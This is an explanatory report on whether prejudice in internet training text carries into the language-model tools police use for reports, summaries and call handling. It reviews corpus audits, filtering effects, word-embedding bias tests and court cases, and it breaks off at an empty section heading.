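# Bias from internet training data in the AI language tools used by police

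## What police use language models for, and what inherited bias means

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a sentence. ChatGPT runs on one, as do a growing number of tools that police officers use or are testing to draft reports, summarize evidence and sort calls from the public. The companies that build these models take much of their training text from the internet, which contains many contemptuous statements about women, Black people, gay people and others. The worry is that this contempt will carry over into the models, and then into police records that prosecutors or judges later read. That worry involves several claims, which are easier to judge separately.

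### From web text to a police tool

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The officer knocked on the" computes a probability for every piece of text that might follow. The probability is high for "door", lower for "window" and close to zero for "moon". The program picks one piece, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process with the longer text, producing a page after a few hundred rounds.

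A language model learns these probabilities in pretraining, the first stage of training. The developer runs real text through the model and measures the probability it gave to each piece that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a one-in-two chance and about 4.6 if the chance was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the penalty slightly smaller. After trillions of pieces of text, the model is good at continuing a passage the way people have tended to continue it. The penalty does not depend on whether the text was true or fair.

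Much of the practice text comes from a web corpus, a very large collection of text gathered from the internet, including news, forums, encyclopaedias, shop listings and fan fiction. Developers add books, computer code and other material.

A freshly pretrained model makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists. Developers address this with post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of instructions properly carried out and on ratings of which answers are better. The model shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well. Developers also discourage slurs and other offensive output at this stage, but they are adjusting the pretrained model rather than starting again from clean text.

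Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, a study of how language models could affect criminal cases in England and Wales, expect most police tools to run on general-purpose models that companies have already trained. Further training on police material is possible but rare. Large models can now often match specially trained ones when the task is described in a prompt, the instruction that a user or a tool's maker gives the model. Some tools also retrieve stored documents, such as the codes of practice on police powers, and give them to the model along with the prompt. Calder and colleagues note that this lowers the risk of invented content but doesn't remove it.

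A typical police tool combines a language model developed outside the police, a prompt, and a transcript or file that the officer provides. The facts should come from the transcript or file. But the tool's word choice, emphasis and interpretation of unclear passages depend partly on what the model learned in training, from text that no police force chose.

### Four kinds of police work

Calder and colleagues list fifteen tasks that police could use language models for within five years, from answering an officer's question about policy to identifying legal points missing from a witness statement. Forces are already trying some of these. Four broad uses matter most for this report.

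The best-known use is drafting documents. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and approves. *AI is writing police reports*, by the criminologists Fradella and White (2026), says that hundreds of US police departments use it. The paper also describes a test of the tool on a past case in Australia, which ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage the woman said there were no threats. In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary has tried a tool called ADA that writes witness statements on the standard police form, the MG11.

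The second use is summarising case files. A single phone can hold more messages than an investigator could read in a month, and someone has to decide which ones matter and which the defence is entitled to see. In its June 2026 announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the British government launched a national centre for police AI and promised pilots in up to ten forces to help officers "triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence". The pilots run over 2026-27, and the government plans to extend them to every force in 2027. Summaries save time, but an officer may never look at what they leave out.

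A third use is handling calls from the public. The same announcement includes £16.5 million for how the public contacts the police, including AI that transcribes calls to 999 (emergencies) and 101 (everything else) and sends non-emergency calls to the right responder. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), opened on 25 November, lists sorting non-emergency calls among the ways police already use AI. "AI" is a loose term here. Categorising calls from their transcripts is a language model's job, but routing callers by the buttons they press is not.

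The last use is the general assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot, which will attempt almost any office task. Under a procedure published in January, Kent Police (2026) give all staff the basic version and some staff a fuller one that can search their emails and files. Officers may not use Copilot to create or improve a witness statement or any other case paper in the MG series. They may use it to build a briefing timeline from witness statements, or to look through evidence and intelligence for patterns and lines of enquiry. Kent Police's stated reason is that such material "does not affect the evidential chain". That may be legally correct, but a briefing still shapes whom officers look for and what they expect to find.

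An officer can also easily use a tool approved for routine writing to help make decisions in a case. Derbyshire Constabulary approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, on condition that officers kept operational and personal data out of it. By October 2026 the police watchdog was investigating allegations that a senior detective there had used Copilot to assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The watchdog had made no finding.

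### What counts as inherited bias

A model has inherited bias when patterns in its training text cause it to treat social groups differently. Suppose one man tells police that his wife hit him, and another man gives the same account about his husband. If a model's summary calls the first incident an assault and the second an argument, it has treated the two men differently. That difference is inherited bias only if it comes from what the model learned from its training text.

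A single mistake is not enough to show that a language model has inherited bias. The invented threat in the Australian test was serious, but one wrong sentence about one household cannot show that the model would have written something else about a different kind of household. The same applies to Copilot's fabricated references to crowd trouble, which West Midlands Police used to justify a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The affair contributed to the chief constable's early retirement. Prejudice may have played a part in the fabrication, or Copilot may invent trouble just as readily about fans from other countries. Finding out would require comparing what it writes about each group.

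Official statements about bias in police AI tend to group different uses together. *Police Chief vows to tackle AI bias in crime-fighting tech* (Jones, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Alex Murray, the national police lead on AI, acknowledged that crime-fighting technology would contain bias and promised stronger safeguards and oversight. *Police AI chief admits that £115m new data centre will produce discriminatory results* (Cocker, 2026) puts it more harshly, and quotes Murray asking, once forces have recognised and minimised bias, "how do you train officers to deal with outputs". Both writers treat his acknowledgement as a statement about police AI in general, made as the police were setting up their national AI centre. The uses Jones mentions alongside it are intelligence analysis, risk assessment and resource allocation.

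The statement is notable because Murray was head of police AI and later became interim director of PoliceAI. But it provides little evidence about language models in particular and none about web text. Police AI can treat people unequally for at least four other reasons.

#### Bias in police data

Predictive policing programs forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and they learn from records of past crime. Those records show what the police found out about, which differs from what happened. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies showing that the chance of a crime coming to police attention varies with race, sex and age, so a program that uses arrests to measure offending can make racial bias worse.

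In a made-up example, two districts each have 100 offences a year. Police patrol the first twice as heavily, and record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. A program that allocates next year's patrols in proportion to these records will send twice as many to the first district. That will again produce twice as many records there, so the forecast will keep looking correct. If the program instead concentrates patrols on whichever district ranks highest, the gap will grow. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK forces used systems of this general kind. Computer Weekly summarised its argument as a feedback loop in which over-policed groups are over-represented in the data, which leads to more policing. The same problem can occur in a program that uses no language model and has never processed text from the web.

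#### Errors with faces

Facial recognition compares a photograph with stored photographs, and it can make more mistakes with some faces than with others. The Home Office had the National Physical Laboratory test how accurately, and how evenly across groups, the software that searches images on the UK's Police National Database performed (NPL, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports the false match rates in what the test report called "a limited set of circumstances". The rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

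The laboratory found these very large gaps by counting the wrong answers for each group, which is possible because a face search has a right answer. The gaps are not evidence of how a program handles words.

#### Slant already in the record

Bias in an officer's own writing is hard to separate from inherited bias because both can appear in the same document. Suppose an officer describes a Black teenager as "aggressive" and a white teenager as "upset", though they behaved identically. A faithful summary repeats both words and spreads the officer's bias to new readers. Inherited bias would be anything the model adds, such as changing "aggressive" to "violent" for the Black teenager while leaving "upset" unchanged for the white teenager.

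Police leaders know about the first half of this problem, bias in police data. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) has said that its data office is looking for "potential bias that could be amplified by AI" in that data. Amplification implies that someone could compare the bias before and after AI is used. To find out what the model itself contributes, a tester has to change only the boy described in the record, keep everything else the same, and see whether the summary changes.

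#### Slant that the user asks for

In the clearest example, which has reached the Court of Appeal, a police officer produced a victim personal statement by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot. In England, victims can use these statements to tell the court how a crime has affected them. The defendant, Jerome Gibson, pleaded guilty to four offences, including inflicting grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and received 44 months in prison.

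In *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) set out what the officer typed into Copilot. The officer asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", told Copilot to make it meet the higher category of harm for sentencing, quoted from the sentencing guideline, and said the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence" and to make a judge weep. The resulting statement drew on things the victim had said, but the court remarked that it read very much like a piece of advocacy.

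In its judgment of 22 September 2026, *R v Jerome Gibson* [2026] EWCA Crim 1302, the court called this use of AI "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Gibson's sentence still stood. The sentencing judge had recognised the problem with the statement and had relied on only a few facts from the interview: that Gibson wore a balaclava, and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. Murray had said in June that several forces had instructions to stop using AI for court statements.

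The case meets neither part of the definition of inherited bias. Nobody compared the statement with one for a victim from another group, and the slant obviously came from the officer's instructions. A model trained only on fair text would still have written a tearful statement, because the officer asked for one. Dolan and Hill read the judgment similarly, as directed at an officer who corrupted the evidence and happened to use AI to do it.

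An instruction to make a judge weep doesn't specify what should be moving about a victim, so the model draws on its training text for that. If the same prompt and interview produced a more pitiable victim when she had a typically white name than when she had a typically Black one, the requested slant would itself contain inherited bias. *Gibson* offers no evidence either way. Testing for this would require a second transcript, identical apart from the name.

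### Harm in the description and harm in the decision

Unequal treatment by a text tool can cause two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when the tool describes one group less accurately or less favourably than another. For example, a drafting tool might tend to call women "hysterical" where it calls men "distressed", which is harmful even if no case ends differently as a result. Allocational harm occurs when one group receives worse decisions or services than another. A call-sorting tool that puts callers with a certain dialect further down the queue causes this harm, even if it produces no offensive words.

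In police work the first can lead to the second, because later decisions rest on the description. Fradella and White point out that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. In most cases, then, no trial tests the police report, and it is often the main account used to settle the case. Calder and colleagues describe how the problem can arise in England and Wales. For serious offences, a prosecutor asks whether there is enough reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest, considering such things as the suspect's age and maturity. If a language model adds something to a witness statement, a weak case may look strong enough to charge. The addition can also weaken a case if the defence spots it and uses it to cast doubt on an honest witness.

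A skewed adjective does not necessarily change an outcome. The judge in *Gibson* disregarded a whole page of them. Only evidence can show how often differences in wording change what happens to people, and the frequency may well vary by police task.

### The argument in five claims

Put in order, the case for worrying about inherited bias in police text tools goes like this:

1. Web text carries prejudice against some social groups.
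2. Pretraining passes that prejudice on to language models.
3. The prejudice survives post-training, at least in part.
4. It changes what the models produce when they do police tasks.
5. The changed output survives review by officers and reaches decisions about people.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, but none guarantees the next. A model could absorb ugly associations and then lose nearly all of them in post-training. It could keep them and still summarise a burglary file evenly, because the task doesn't bring them out. An officer could correct an uneven summary. The conclusion fails if any one claim is false, so accepting it requires evidence for all five. The evidence must also be of different kinds, since counting what is on the web can support the first claim but not the fifth.

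*Gibson* is a poor guide to inherited bias, because the slant in that case was strong enough for a judge to see in the text. Inherited bias might change only a single word, and an officer who checks one report against one recording never sees what the tool would have written if the suspect had a different name.

People who assess police AI have so far tended to consider text tools less risky than other uses. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics for a day to rate thirteen uses of AI, with racial bias as the explicit theme. All four groups that rated predictive profiling of individuals called the risk unacceptable. Of the three that rated classifying and summarising reports, one called the risk low and two called it medium. Groups disagreed more about transcribing and translating calls and interviews, which one in five rejected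 outright. The groups were small and drawn largely from people already engaged in work on race and policing, and they rated their concern about the tools without measuring bias.

Kent Police went further and concluded, in the assessment attached to its Copilot procedure, that the proposals would have "no potential or actual differential impact" on grounds including race, sex and sexual orientation. If the fourth claim is true of the tasks Kent permits, that assessment is wrong. The procedure does provide for a yearly audit of AI applications to catch any bias. The government has also promised independent tests of police AI models for accuracy and bias, building on its tests of live facial recognition, but a summary, unlike a face match, has no single right answer to check it against.

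## How prejudice in web text gets into a language model

For most commercial models, outsiders cannot directly test the first claim, that web text carries prejudice, because only the company has the training text. With access, this should be the easiest of the five claims to test, since anyone could count what is in the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers had dealt with harmful text before training. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that did not mention the subject.

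Researchers audit public corpora of web text, most of which derive from Common Crawl, a San Francisco nonprofit that has been copying large parts of the web since 2011. The raw copies contain a lot of junk, so other groups publish cleaned versions, such as C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), made from the April 2019 crawl, and the far larger FineWeb, released in 2024. Commercial developers have used Common Crawl too. Filtered text from it made up 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Outsiders can't check the figure for the models police tools use now, so audits of public corpora provide only indirect evidence about those models.

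### Who writes the text, and about whom

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a corpus of billions of pages leaves people out, because every step from getting online to passing a developer's filter favours people whose views are already dominant. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, by following links posted on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. On Wikipedia, women and girls made up 8.8–15% of contributors. The paper also cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open.

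Because young men are overrepresented among the writers of the training text, Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views make up a larger share of that text than of public opinion. Their figures support only the weaker claim that some slant is likely, since finding out what those men wrote requires reading the pages.

The text is also heavily American. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages were hosted in the United States. India, with many tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. These figures are rough, since a page may be hosted in a different country from its author, but a British force using a model trained on such text is probably getting a good deal of American usage and assumptions.

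Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from the August 2024 crawl and matched the names in them to entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and 79% of those mentions were of men. The count included only people notable enough to have an entry, so the figure partly reflects who becomes famous, but it is still the mix that a model trains on.

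### How much of it is hateful

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) was the first well-known attempt to count hateful pages. It took a 1% sample of the crawl of late 2020, which left 5.8 million pages after sorting by language, and ran three hate-speech detectors over them. The first flagged any page containing at least three terms from a list of abusive terms, which came to 6.4% of pages. The other two, programs trained on social media and forum posts, flagged 4.0% and 5.2%.

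The three methods flagged similar totals, but often different pages. The term list mostly caught racial slurs. One trained program also caught debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race. Many of the pages the other program flagged were pornography describing violence against women or men of particular ethnic groups. The samples Luccioni and Viviano print include abuse of Jews, Arabs, Black people, Asians, gay men and white people. At least one term from their separate list of sexual terms appeared on 2.4% of pages.

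*Towards Safer Pretraining*, a more recent audit, reports a much lower figure for hate. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Omni classify three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Their instructions separated pages that promote something harmful from pages that only discuss it, such as a news report on a racist attack.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
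|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Discusses hate or violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Harmful sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Harmful content of any kind | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Much of the drop from around 5% to 0.3% probably comes from separating racist pages from pages about racism, which a list of slurs cannot do. The newer method also makes mistakes. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, 27% of the pages it called hateful or violent were not, and it missed 39% of the pages the experts had put in that category. But the order of magnitude is believable, and 0.3% of C4's 365 million pages is still about 1.1 million.

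Neither audit counted hateful pages by target, so it is hard to tell how much of this abuse targets women, for instance, compared with Muslims. Both audits covered only English. Text in other languages can be much worse, which matters for any police force that uses a language model to translate. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites an audit of a translation corpus built from Common Crawl, which found that pornography made up more than 10% of the content for eleven languages and 24% for one language pair.

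Prejudice also appears in text that isn't hateful. Dodge and colleagues found every paragraph in C4 that mentioned the word "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the emotionally loaded words around it. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and absent in Al Jazeera articles. Some of this must come from writing about wars, which inevitably uses grim words. A model trained on the text is still trained on those words next to "Arab", and deleting every hateful page would leave most of that pattern in place.

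### What filters remove along with the hate

Developers try to delete the worst pages before training. With hundreds of millions of pages to check, they need an automatic rule. The rule for C4 was simply to remove any page that contained a word from a list of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and a few are racial slurs. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

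The list removed a lot of pornography, as intended, but also a fair amount of ordinary writing about gay people. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list and examined the 30 million or so pages it had removed. They grouped a sample of 100,000 by topic, and only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned any other kind of identity the researchers checked, including race and religion. Among the deleted pages they read, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

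Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate which variety of English each page was in. They found that the word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English (the variety that many Black Americans speak) and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of pages in English associated with white Americans. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in the white-associated variety and 0.07% were in African American English.

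The 42% should be treated with caution because the dialect program often mislabels web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had three native speakers of African American English read C4 pages that the program had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in only 45% of pages in the best group, and in 23% where the program's confidence score was highest. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the "African American English" that the word list removed was therefore probably junk. However, Deas and colleagues also counted grammatical features directly, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that the word list had made all of them rarer.

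Deleting text about a group can make the remaining text more hostile to it. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages about gay people, 60 friendly and 40 hostile. Half of the friendly pages contain a rude word on the filter's list, because their writers discuss sex frankly or use an old slur for themselves. Only five of the hostile pages do, because their writers prefer phrases like "the traditional family". The filter leaves 30 friendly pages and 35 hostile ones, so the friendly share falls from 60% to 46%. Nobody has published such a count for C4, so this invented example shows only how the harm could arise.

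The African American English that remains in web training text may also be a caricature. Deas and colleagues' readers judged that about a quarter of the C4 pages they agreed were human-written African American English, or something like it, reinforced stereotypes. That figure is uncertain because the readers agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. Other findings are firmer. About 12% of the pages that the program had assigned to the dialect shared long runs of words with hip-hop lyrics, and the readers thought 51% of the texts with dialect features were probably not written by native speakers. Some of those texts were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. A model has few other examples of the dialect to learn from, and these lyrics and adverts are unlike a police interview with a Black teenager.

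Newer filters are usually programs trained to recognise toxic or low-quality text. Deas and colleagues tested sixteen, and thirteen were more likely to keep text in white-associated English than in African American English. But they chose the test pages with the same unreliable dialect program, so some of the filters may have been rejecting lists of rappers' names rather than dialect.

The old word list is still in use, and Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) included it in the newest audit of this kind, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran four filters over sentences from the August 2024 crawl and kept those that at least one filter flagged. Of the sentences kept, the word list had flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. These rates are high partly because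 every sentence in the comparison had already been flagged by at least one filter, so they don't show how many mentions a developer would lose overall. A second list, made up of slurs, flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences by hand and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

Different filters skew the text in different directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested quality filters, which keep pages that resemble some trusted source. The strictest removed 45% of the sentences naming Western men and 33% of those naming Western women. Quality filters also do little to remove hateful text, which passes easily if it is written in full sentences. Luccioni and Viviano scored their pages by how closely the writing resembled Wikipedia's. In the best-scoring third, the share of pages with ten or more sexual terms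 fell from 0.73% to 0.08%, but one of their detectors flagged 5.8% of that third as hateful, slightly more than in the whole sample.

Some recent developers filter more carefully and publish their methods. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers trained separate toxicity classifiers for nine languages, though they exempted collections of educational pages, which they considered clean enough. Developers can reduce the amount of hate in a corpus, but the evidence from C4 onwards suggests that they have been less successful at doing so without also removing text by or about the people it targets.

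### How training passes a pattern on

The second claim is that pretraining passes prejudice from the text to the model. This should happen because training reduces a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 80 continue with "she" and 20 with "he". (The numbers are invented.) If the model gives "she" a probability of *p* and "he" the remaining 1 − *p*, its average penalty over the 100 sentences is:

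average penalty = −0.8 × ln(*p*) − 0.2 × ln(1 − *p*)

| Probability given to "she" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |

The penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.8, where 0.8/*p* equals 0.2/(1 − *p*) and the slope is zero. A model that gave each sex a probability of 0.5 would score worse, and training would push it away from 0.5 until it matched the text. This happens without anyone intending it, because training rewards accurate prediction of the text. The same arithmetic applies if the sentence begins with "The Arab man was" and the next word is an insult.

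A language model uses the same internal numbers for many similar phrases, which is why it can continue a sentence that nobody has written before. For the same reason, a pattern learned from sentences about nurses can affect a sentence about a care assistant.

#### From 80% to 94%

A model that has learned a probability of 0.8 for "she" in sentences about nurses may still write "she" more than 80% of the time, because the tool's maker decides how the program picks a word from the probabilities. If the program always picks the most likely word, it will write "she" for every nurse, and the 20% of training sentences with "he" will have no effect on the output.

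Many tools instead pick words at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours likely words. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, so "she" appears 80% of the time and "he" 20%. At 0.5, the program squares them, giving 0.64 for "she" and 0.04 for "he". After rescaling, "she" appears about 94% of the time (0.64 divided by 0.68). Low temperatures are attractive for official writing because they make the output more predictable, but they also strengthen tendencies in the training text, so that the less likely word rarely appears.

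Researchers call this kind of growth "amplification," and it can also happen during training. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports a 2017 finding by Zhao and colleagues that programs trained to label images showed more gender bias than the images they learned from. The evidence for written text is harder to interpret. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared news articles written by several older language models with the *New York Times* and Reuters originals. In ChatGPT's articles, the share of gendered words that were male differed from the original's by an average of 15 percentage points. But the measure ignores direction, so an article with too many female words counts the same as one with too many male words.

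Amplification can also build up over generations of models, because machine-written text ends up on the web and in later corpora. C4 already contained many machine-translated patents in 2019, and Dodge and colleagues expected the share of machine-generated text to grow. If a new model learned about nurses only from text written at a temperature of 0.5, it would start with a 94% probability of "she". Used at the same temperature, it would write "she" 99.6% of the time. Developers mix in plenty of human writing, so the real effect must be much weaker.

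#### When the input settles the matter

The nurse example uses an unfinished sentence with no other information, which is seldom how police tools work. If the prompt contains a transcript that calls the nurse "he", the relevant frequencies come from sentences that have already called a nurse "he", and these nearly always continue with "he". A pronoun stated in the input therefore normally overrides the general pattern, and a stated name, age or injury usually does too.

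When a model summarises a witness's statement, the transcript limits how far bias from the training data can affect the summary, but it leaves some choices open. If a witness says "I was shouting at him to stop", the model has to choose a pronoun for the witness in a third-person summary. It also has to choose between words such as "shouted", "screamed" and "became aggressive". All three could pass for accurate, and the model chooses among them by their probabilities, which may depend on who seems to be speaking.

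The same dependence on context suggests that openly hateful pages are a smaller danger for police work than milder prejudice in ordinary text. Mendu and colleagues had six pretrained models, which had not yet had post-training, continue the openings of web pages. About 1% of the resulting texts were hateful or violent when the opening was harmless, compared with 65% when the opening was already hateful or violent. The 65% figure is inflated because the label covered the opening as well as the continuation. Models seem to learn that hate mostly follows hate, so a burglary statement is unlikely to bring out the vocabulary of a racist forum. Milder patterns, like the one with the nurse, run through ordinary text of every kind, so a burglary statement could bring them out.

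Dodge and colleagues came close to showing that a model had picked up one of these milder patterns from its training text. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining had used C4, on 294,000 questions that each asked it to choose between people from two ethnic groups. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver, without giving any information that could settle it. Across the set, the model tended to give "Jewish" the flattering answers and "Arab" the unflattering ones, which matched the slant in C4's paragraphs. The researchers noted that they had not shown a causal link. Showing one would require training the same model twice, on two versions of the corpus that differ only in the slant.

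### Measuring what the text taught

The best-known evidence for the second claim predates ChatGPT and comes from simpler programs called word embeddings. A word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, usually about 300, based on the words that appear near it in a collection of text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and words that appear in similar contexts, like "doctor" and "surgeon", get arrows that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

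*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts the implicit association test, from psychology, to these arrows. In the original test, people sort words by pressing keys, and most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people link the two ideas. The adapted test replaces speed with the cosine of the angle between two words' arrows.

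Their test needs two sets of attribute words, say *A* (pleasant) and *B* (unpleasant). For any other word *w*, its association is:

*s*(*w*) = average cosine between *w* and the words in *A* − average cosine between *w* and the words in *B*

If a name has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.10. The test then compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as typically white and typically Black first names:

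effect size = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* across both sets

Dividing by the standard deviation expresses the gap relative to how much the individual words vary. The largest possible value is 2, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers worked out how often a random split of the target words into two equal sets would produce one as big.

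They applied the test to a ready-made embedding trained on 840 billion words and symbols from Common Crawl. Their 2016 draft gives these results:

| Comparison | More closely associated with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, against insects | Pleasant words | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, against weapons | Pleasant words | 1.53 |
| European American names, against African American names | Pleasant words | 1.41 |
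| Male names, against female names | Career rather than family | 1.81 |
| Male words, against female words | Maths rather than arts | 1.06 |
| Male words, against female words | Science rather than arts | 1.24 |

For the racial comparison, a random split of the names would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred million tries. In this embedding, the Black names were relatively closer to the unpleasant words, including crime terms such as "assault", "murder" and "jail", and the white names were relatively closer to the pleasant words, including "honest" and "gentle".

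The result holds up fairly well. Caliskan and colleagues found similar effects in an embedding trained on Google News, which suggests that the effects don't come mainly from the nastier parts of the web. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test with much longer word lists and confirmed the racial difference, but found no clear difference in how positive the associations were for male and female names. The sexism in these embeddings seems to be about what women do rather than whether people like them, so a test for hostility alone would miss it.

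This kind of embedding gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model represents the word differently depending on context. The test shows that the associations are in the text and that a purely statistical procedure can pick them up, but it doesn't show whether a modern language model still acts on them after post-training.

### The objection that models only mirror the world

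Most nurses are women, so one could argue that a model that associates nurses with women has learned a fact, and that the association shouldn't be called prejudice.

A good part of what a language model absorbs about gender matches the real world, and Caliskan and colleagues supplied the best evidence for this. They measured how strongly a word embedding linked 50 occupations, among them officer, investigator, lawyer and paramedic, with female words, and compared the scores with the share of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. They called such associations "veridical", meaning that they reflect reality.

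However, a high correlation shows only that the embedding ranks the occupations in roughly the right order, not that its associations are the right strength. Suppose the true shares of women in three jobs are 10%, 50% and 90%, and a model acts as if they were 1%, 50% and 99%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model treats the minority in the first and third jobs as a tenth of its true size. Low sampling temperatures produce this kind of exaggeration.

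Published text is also not a fair sample of the world. *The Gender Gap Tracker* found that women were under 30% of the people quoted by seven Canadian news outlets between 2018 and 2020, though they are about half the population. Some of that gap may reflect real differences, such as who holds public office. Pictures have a similar problem. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that the growing number of images online makes gender bias considerably worse.

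Some associations, such as the one between the name Jamal and unpleasant words, have no real-world statistic for a model to mirror. Crime vocabulary may explain some of this association, but most of it remains without such words. A defender of the mirror view might argue that the link runs through crime, because news reports often mention Black suspects and prisoners and the original list of unpleasant words included "jail" and "murder". In a draft paper, Caliskan and colleagues tested one set of names, taken from a study of hiring, against two word lists. The effect size was 1.50 with the original list and 1.28 with a shorter list, which had unpleasant words such as "agony", "nasty" and "awful" but none for crimes or punishment.

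The hiring study suggests that the association resembles prejudice in people. American employers received nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and those with white names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. An employer who prefers Greg to Jamal when their résumés are the same is not basing that preference on a fact about Jamal.

The objection also has a problem when the statistic is true. If a model has to guess a pronoun for each of 100 nurses, 80 of them women, always writing "she" produces 20 mistakes, one for each man. Writing "she" at random 80% of the time produces about 32 mistakes, split evenly between men and women. The first method therefore looks better when judged by average accuracy, even though all its mistakes are about the people who differ from the majority.

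Suppose a caller says "my partner's hit me" and gives no names or pronouns. If most such accounts in the training text describe a man hitting a woman, the model's summary probably will too, and it will be wrong for a man whose husband hit him. This kind of error matters more in a police file than in a novel because an official record is about a particular person. A tool could avoid it by writing "the caller" and "the caller's partner", though the prose would be slightly stiff.

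The model's guesses cause a subtler harm when they are right more often than not. A prosecutor who reads that a suspect "became aggressive" takes it as information about that suspect. If the model produced the phrase partly because of what people write about young Black men in general, the prosecutor is mistaking a generalisation for an observation. The phrase will then seem to give independent support to any assumptions the prosecutor already holds about young Black men.

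Caliskan and colleagues doubt that a purely technical fix could separate the harmful associations from the rest. A model learns to associate both insects and Black names with unpleasantness by the same procedure, and the second association can't be identified as prejudice from the numbers alone. People have to identify it from what they know about the society and its history. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan argues against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" biases from the language and in favour of deciding explicitly which ones are acceptable in a given use. For a police tool, that would mean deciding before it is used which facts about a person may affect the wording of a record, and then testing whether any others do.

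## Sexism, racism and homophobia in what models write

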